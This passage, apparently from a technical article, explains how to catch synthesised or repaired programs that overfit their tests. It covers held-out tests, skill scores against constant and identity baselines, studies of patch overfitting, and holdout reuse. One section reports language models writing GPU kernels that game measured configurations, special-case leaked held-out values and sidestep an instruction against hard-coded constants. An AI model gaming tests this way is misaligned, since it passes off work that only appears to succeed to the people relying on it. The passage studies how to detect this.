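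Simplification may be more useful here than a penalty. Deleting every part of that kernel that doesn't affect the test results would remove the fallback, which never runs at the tested size, and leave a program that returns its input. The same procedure would remove the unused convolution from a kernel that returns a constant. A reviewer could then see in a line or two what passed the tests. The shortened version would be for reading only, since the procedure also deletes legitimate code for cases the tests don't cover.

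## Held-out testing and comparison with trivial baselines

Length penalties and simplification both rely on the tests that guided the search. A held-out test uses cases that were not used in the search. If a program scores much lower on these cases than on the ones that guided the search, its success depended on those particular cases.

Suppose a program must use today's weather records to forecast whether tomorrow will be dry or wet, in a place where 70% of days are dry and 80% of days have the same weather as the day before.

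| Program | Seen days | Unseen days | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| table of past records, random guess otherwise | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| always "dry" | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| same as today | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| a useful forecast | 88% | 86% | 2 points |

The drop in score from training to held-out data exposes the lookup table, which falls from perfect to chance, but not the program that outputs a constant or the one that copies its input. Anyone who looked only at the drop would rank both above the useful forecast.

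A constant program scores almost as well on held-out cases as on training cases because it takes only one number from the training data. If that number is the mean of n training answers with variance s², the program's expected squared error is s²(1 − 1/n) on the training cases and s²(1 + 1/n) on held-out cases. With 100 training examples, the difference is 2% of the variance. An identity function takes nothing from the training data, so its two scores differ only by chance.

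### Skill scores

Catching these two programs requires a comparison with what a trivial program would score on the same cases. Weather forecasters use a skill score for this:

skill = 1 − (error of the program / error of the baseline)

A perfect program has a skill of 1, a program that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has negative skill. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, lists three common baselines: random chance, persistence (repeating the latest observation) and climatology (the long-term average). Accuracy alone can mislead because some weather is easier to forecast.

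R², the usual measure of how well a formula fits data, is a skill score with squared error as the error and the mean as the baseline:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a correct answer, ŷᵢ is the program's output and ȳ is the mean of the correct answers.

For yes-or-no questions, the baseline can be a program that always gives the more common answer. The skill of a program with 90% accuracy then depends on how common that answer is:

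| Share of the more common answer | Baseline error | Skill at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | −1 |

In the second row, 90% accuracy shows no skill, because a constant output achieves it too. But a nontrivial program can also have a skill of 0. Suppose 10 of 100 patients are ill, and a program flags all ten along with ten healthy people. It is right 90% of the time, as is a program that always outputs "healthy", but it is far more useful to a doctor. An error measure that penalises missed illnesses more than false alarms would distinguish the two.

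Skill also has to be measured on unseen cases. On the seen days, the weather table has a perfect skill of 1. On the unseen days, with "same as today" as the baseline, its skill is −1.5, compared with −0.5 for "always dry" and 0.3 for the useful forecast.

If the baseline makes no errors, the formula divides by zero. This happens when the task is ReLU, no test input is negative, and the baseline returns its input. No program can show any skill until someone changes the tests.

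### Why one baseline is not enough

Always returning the mean and repeating the last value can each look skilful when compared with the other. In the earlier series with a correlation of 0.9, repeating the last value leaves a squared error of 0.2 of the variance. A program with a squared error of 0.25 of the variance has a respectable-looking R² of 0.75, but its skill against repeating the last value is −0.25. At a correlation of 0.3, a program that always returns the mean has a skill of 0.29 against repeating the last value.

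Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports that forecasters generally agree that the more accurate of the naive methods should be the baseline. Murphy argues for a stricter baseline, the best weighted average of the mean and the last value, which is the straight-line prediction described earlier. At a correlation of 0.5, predicting either the mean or the last value gives a mean squared error equal to the variance, while the weighted average gives 0.75 of it. A program could therefore show a skill of 0.25 against both simple baselines by averaging them.

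According to Murphy, meteorologists had known this for about 30 years and had hardly used it. El Niño researchers later adopted a baseline of this type called ENSO-CLIPER (Lloyd Hughes, 2004). This "no skill" forecast combines persistence, the recent trend and climatology, and serves as a control for more sophisticated models.

In program synthesis, simple baselines take almost no effort to test. The tester submits a constant function and an identity function to the checker as if they were candidates, and reports their scores beside those of the synthesised programs.

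### Repaired programs

In program repair, the identity baseline returns the faulty program unchanged. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) uses 998 small, faulty programs that students wrote for six exercises in a first programming course. Each exercise had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the exercise description, and a tool generated the other to run every branch of a model solution.

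GenProg and a second repair system, TrpAutoRepair, used only the instructor's tests to produce patches. For both systems, the median patch that passed all of those tests passed 75% of the held-out generated tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair's patch often made it worse and GenProg's brought no substantial improvement, so leaving the program unchanged was a strong baseline.

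One exercise asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. GenProg worked from the generated tests, and one of its patches added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first and no earlier rule applies. Only one generated test, with input 2, 0, 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its median happens to be the third number. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. It passed every generated test but failed two of the instructor's, one more than before.

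Shortening GenProg's patches didn't help, although simplification had repaired many evolved programs in Helmuth and colleagues' work. The median patch suggests why, since it needs its faulty rule to pass the test, and no procedure that preserves the test results can delete that rule.

The students' own corrections also failed on unseen tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the two systems. The programs had only 13 to 24 lines, with six to ten tests in each set, so the 75% figure is coarse and may not hold for large software. Le, Thung and colleagues, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, found the same problem in systems that reason about a program's meaning, so it isn't limited to random search.

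### Evolved programs

Genetic programming researchers include held-out tests in their definition of success. Helmuth and Spector's (2015) benchmark of 29 textbook problems requires a program to make no errors on either the training examples or a withheld set. Pantridge, Helmuth and colleagues, in *On the Difficulty of Benchmarking Inductive Program Synthesis Methods*, describe stopping evolution at the first program that passes every training example and only then testing that program on the separate set. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) follows the same rule and draws new training examples for every run.

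If a program must pass every test case to count as a solution, a separate baseline is unnecessary, because a constant or an identity function can't pass them all unless the task is trivial. More than 80 papers had used the original PSB benchmark, which applies this standard, by the time its successor, *PSB2*, appeared in 2021.

Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) compared genetic programming with GPT-4o on the successor's 25 tasks in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*. They gave each system 50 or 200 training examples and tested the resulting programs on 2,000 others. Genetic programming solved fewer tasks with 50 examples than with 200, as did GPT-4o when it saw only examples. When GPT-4o also had a description of the task, it solved no fewer tasks with 50 examples, since the description rules out wrong programs that the examples allow.

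A program that passes 2,000 random cases is wrong on less than about 0.15% of such cases, with 95% confidence. However, the training examples begin with hand-picked edge cases, such as an empty list, but the 2,000 test cases are all random. A program that computes ordinary answers properly but memorises the answers to the edge cases would therefore pass both sets. Keeping some edge cases for the final test would catch such a program.

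The share of programs that fit their examples but fail on unseen ones depends on the task and the search method. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) reports that, on 200 list-processing tasks, genetic programming found 65 programs that fit their examples, and 57 of them (88%) also passed 100 unseen examples. Across six search methods, the pass rate on unseen examples ranged from 82% to 96%, but the method with 96% had solved only 24 fairly easy tasks.

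### Kernels tuned to the test

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) ran a held-out test on language models that improve GPU kernels. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU code. In each round, the model rewrote the best kernel so far, and the new version replaced the old one if it scored higher on a few configurations, such as particular array sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the best kernel on one configuration that the search had never run.

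No prompt included instructions to cheat, and the task descriptions required code that worked for general parameters. During the search, 53 winning kernels ran at least 5% faster than the starting kernel. On the held-out configuration, 16 of them (30%) either gave wrong outputs or fell short of the 5% speedup.

Gallego distinguishes four kinds of failure. The speedups below are relative to the starting kernel:

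| Kind | What the kernel does | Example | In the search | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tunes the code for measured configurations and neglects the rest | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B | contains wrong code that the search never ran | Gemini 3.1 Pro, logup_gkr | 36.5 | wrong output |
| C | has a special branch for the held-out configuration | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak | 10.4 | 15.7 |
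| D | uses a method that suits only the measured sizes or data | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sorting of numbers | 6.87 | 1.02 |

Nine of the 16 failures were of kind A, two of kind B and three of kind D. The other two were harmless because the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration.

Kind C kernels aren't among the 16, because they passed. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winners contained code written for it. When Gallego repeated those three tasks with the details removed, the branches that depended on the leak disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68. But the overall pass rate hardly changed, at seven of nine with the leak and eight of nine without it.

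All of these kernels perform the required computation on the measured configurations, and none is a constant or an identity function. Many of kind A are correct everywhere but slow. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, as with the loop bound of 64. Here the description asked for general code, and eight of the nine kernels of kind A were slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. A test of correctness alone would have accepted all nine, so a held-out test for kernels also has to compare their speed with that of the unchanged starting kernel.

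Instructions didn't prevent the problem. The sumcheck description forbade building configuration values into the code as constants. Opus 4.7's kernel read the value at runtime, but then branched on whether it was 2, which it was in every measured configuration. Searching the code for such branches is easy and catches the explicit cases, but it misses others, such as a kernel with no new branch that ran at 0.34 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration because that configuration needed too many registers.

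The 30% is a rough estimate. Gallego used one type of chip and ran each model once per task, and a language model graded the failures. A second automatic grader agreed on 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the sumcheck run, the model found a different shortcut, but the held-out speedup was again about 0.89.

### Ruling out recall

Held-out inputs can't show whether a language model worked out a program or remembered it from training. A remembered program also works on new inputs, so its accuracy doesn't drop on them.

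Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, asked Claude to reconstruct the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. The 47 programs came from public collections, so Claude might have seen them before. To distinguish recall from inference, the researchers replaced ten of them with versions that had one deliberate change in behaviour but kept the original names. On unseen inputs, Claude's reconstructions agreed with the altered programs 98.1% of the time and with the originals only 40.9% of the time, which recall of the originals can't explain.

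For the full set, they compared Claude with a classical method that builds a state machine from the recording, and tested both on random new inputs and on "probes", inputs meant to trigger rare behaviour:

| Inputs | State machine | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| recorded | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| new, random | 39.7% | 94.1% |
| probes | 33.6% | 83.2% |

The recording alone isn't enough to distinguish the two methods. The state machine behaves much like a lookup table, partly because it doesn't track elapsed time and needs 30 separate states to represent a three-second timer.

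An output that never changes is easy to match with a constant, so Chang and Khan also report agreement on new inputs for the 26 programs in which every output changed at least once. It was still 93%. This subset excludes outputs that never change, but an output that changes once in 4,000 steps is almost as easy to match. A stricter test would compare the result with the score of a program that holds each output at its most common value.

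The probes exposed errors that the random inputs had missed. Agreement for one reconstructed pulse generator fell from 100% to 13%. For 31 programs, the researchers then gave fresh copies of Claude a probe recording to work from, and agreement rose from 80% to 98%. They measured the improvement on a second set of probes, because the first had become training data.

### How a held-out set wears out

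A held-out set loses its value when its scores are used to help choose a program. Suppose 1,000 programs each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing. The luckiest will get about 66 right, but its expected accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

If the m candidates are fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set, the possible error is easy to bound. With n held-out cases and probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than

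√( ln(m/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this bound is 3.9 percentage points for one candidate, 7.0 for a thousand and 9.2 for a million. Choosing among many candidates is therefore fairly safe if the held-out set is large.

Error is much harder to bound when the search reacts to the verdicts. After k yes-or-no answers, the search could have produced any of up to 2^k programs, so m = 2^k in the formula and each answer doubles the number of candidates to allow for. Ten answers have about the same effect as 1,000 fixed candidates. After 1,000 answers, the bound for 1,000 cases is 59 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

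Gallego applies a closely related bound to the kernel search. With ten rounds of one yes-or-no answer each, certifying a score to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 test configurations. The search had three, and it gave the model exact timings instead of yes-or-no answers. The bound therefore gave no guarantee for the search's own scores, and only the configuration kept out of the search could show whether a kernel had really improved.

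Such bounds cover the worst case, but a fairly ordinary procedure can also make held-out scores badly misleading. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label. They kept the measurements that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although any classifier's true accuracy on random labels is 50%. The usual warning sign, a gap between the two scores, was missing, and only a fresh set of cases showed the true accuracy.

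Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a gatekeeper between the search and the held-out set:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold such as 0.04, give or take some random noise, report only the training score.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

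The second step gives the search almost no information about the held-out cases, and the noise in the third hides the effect of any single case. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

The number of questions that can be put to a held-out set can grow exponentially with the set's size, but the number of overfitted candidates can grow only about quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises that limit and proposes a mechanism that answers only yes or no. The limit matters in program search because a run that keeps producing lookup tables would soon reach it. A constant would not count towards the limit, since its training and held-out scores agree.

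By the formula that Dwork and colleagues prove, the guarantee also requires about 17 million held-out cases to keep 1,000 answers within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Their experiment worked with looser settings, but without this guarantee. If a reference implementation can supply the answers, drawing new test cases for the final judgement is much simpler. Thresholdout makes more sense when each new case needs a costly measurement or a person's judgement.

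### Varying what cannot be listed

New test cases help less if a model can guess them. Gallego found that some properties of a test come from a short public list. One cryptographic task depends on a modulus, and the published standards use only a handful of values for it, such as 3,329 and 8,380,417. A model can write a fast branch for each without knowing which value the tester has held out. Gallego therefore advises testers to vary properties that a model can't list in advance, such as an array size drawn from a very wide range.

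If the tester draws one of 100,000 equally likely sizes, a kernel with special branches for ten of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a branch for the size drawn. The sizes also shouldn't follow an obvious pattern. Two of Gallego's held-out tests detected specialised kernels because the test grids were 192 and 1,536 cells wide, while the models had specialised the kernels for powers of two such as 256 and 1,024.

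This advice works against branches that check for particular values, but a branch for "any size above 1,000" checks for none and can still cover half the range. The advice also doesn't stop failures of kind D, which come from the statistics of the measured cases. The kernel that sorted numbers into buckets relied on the numbers being spread evenly, and it lost its advantage when a few buckets received most of them. Finding that weakness required data with a different distribution. Testing on new array sizes would also miss the wrong outputs of GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which occur only at the benchmark's exact size.
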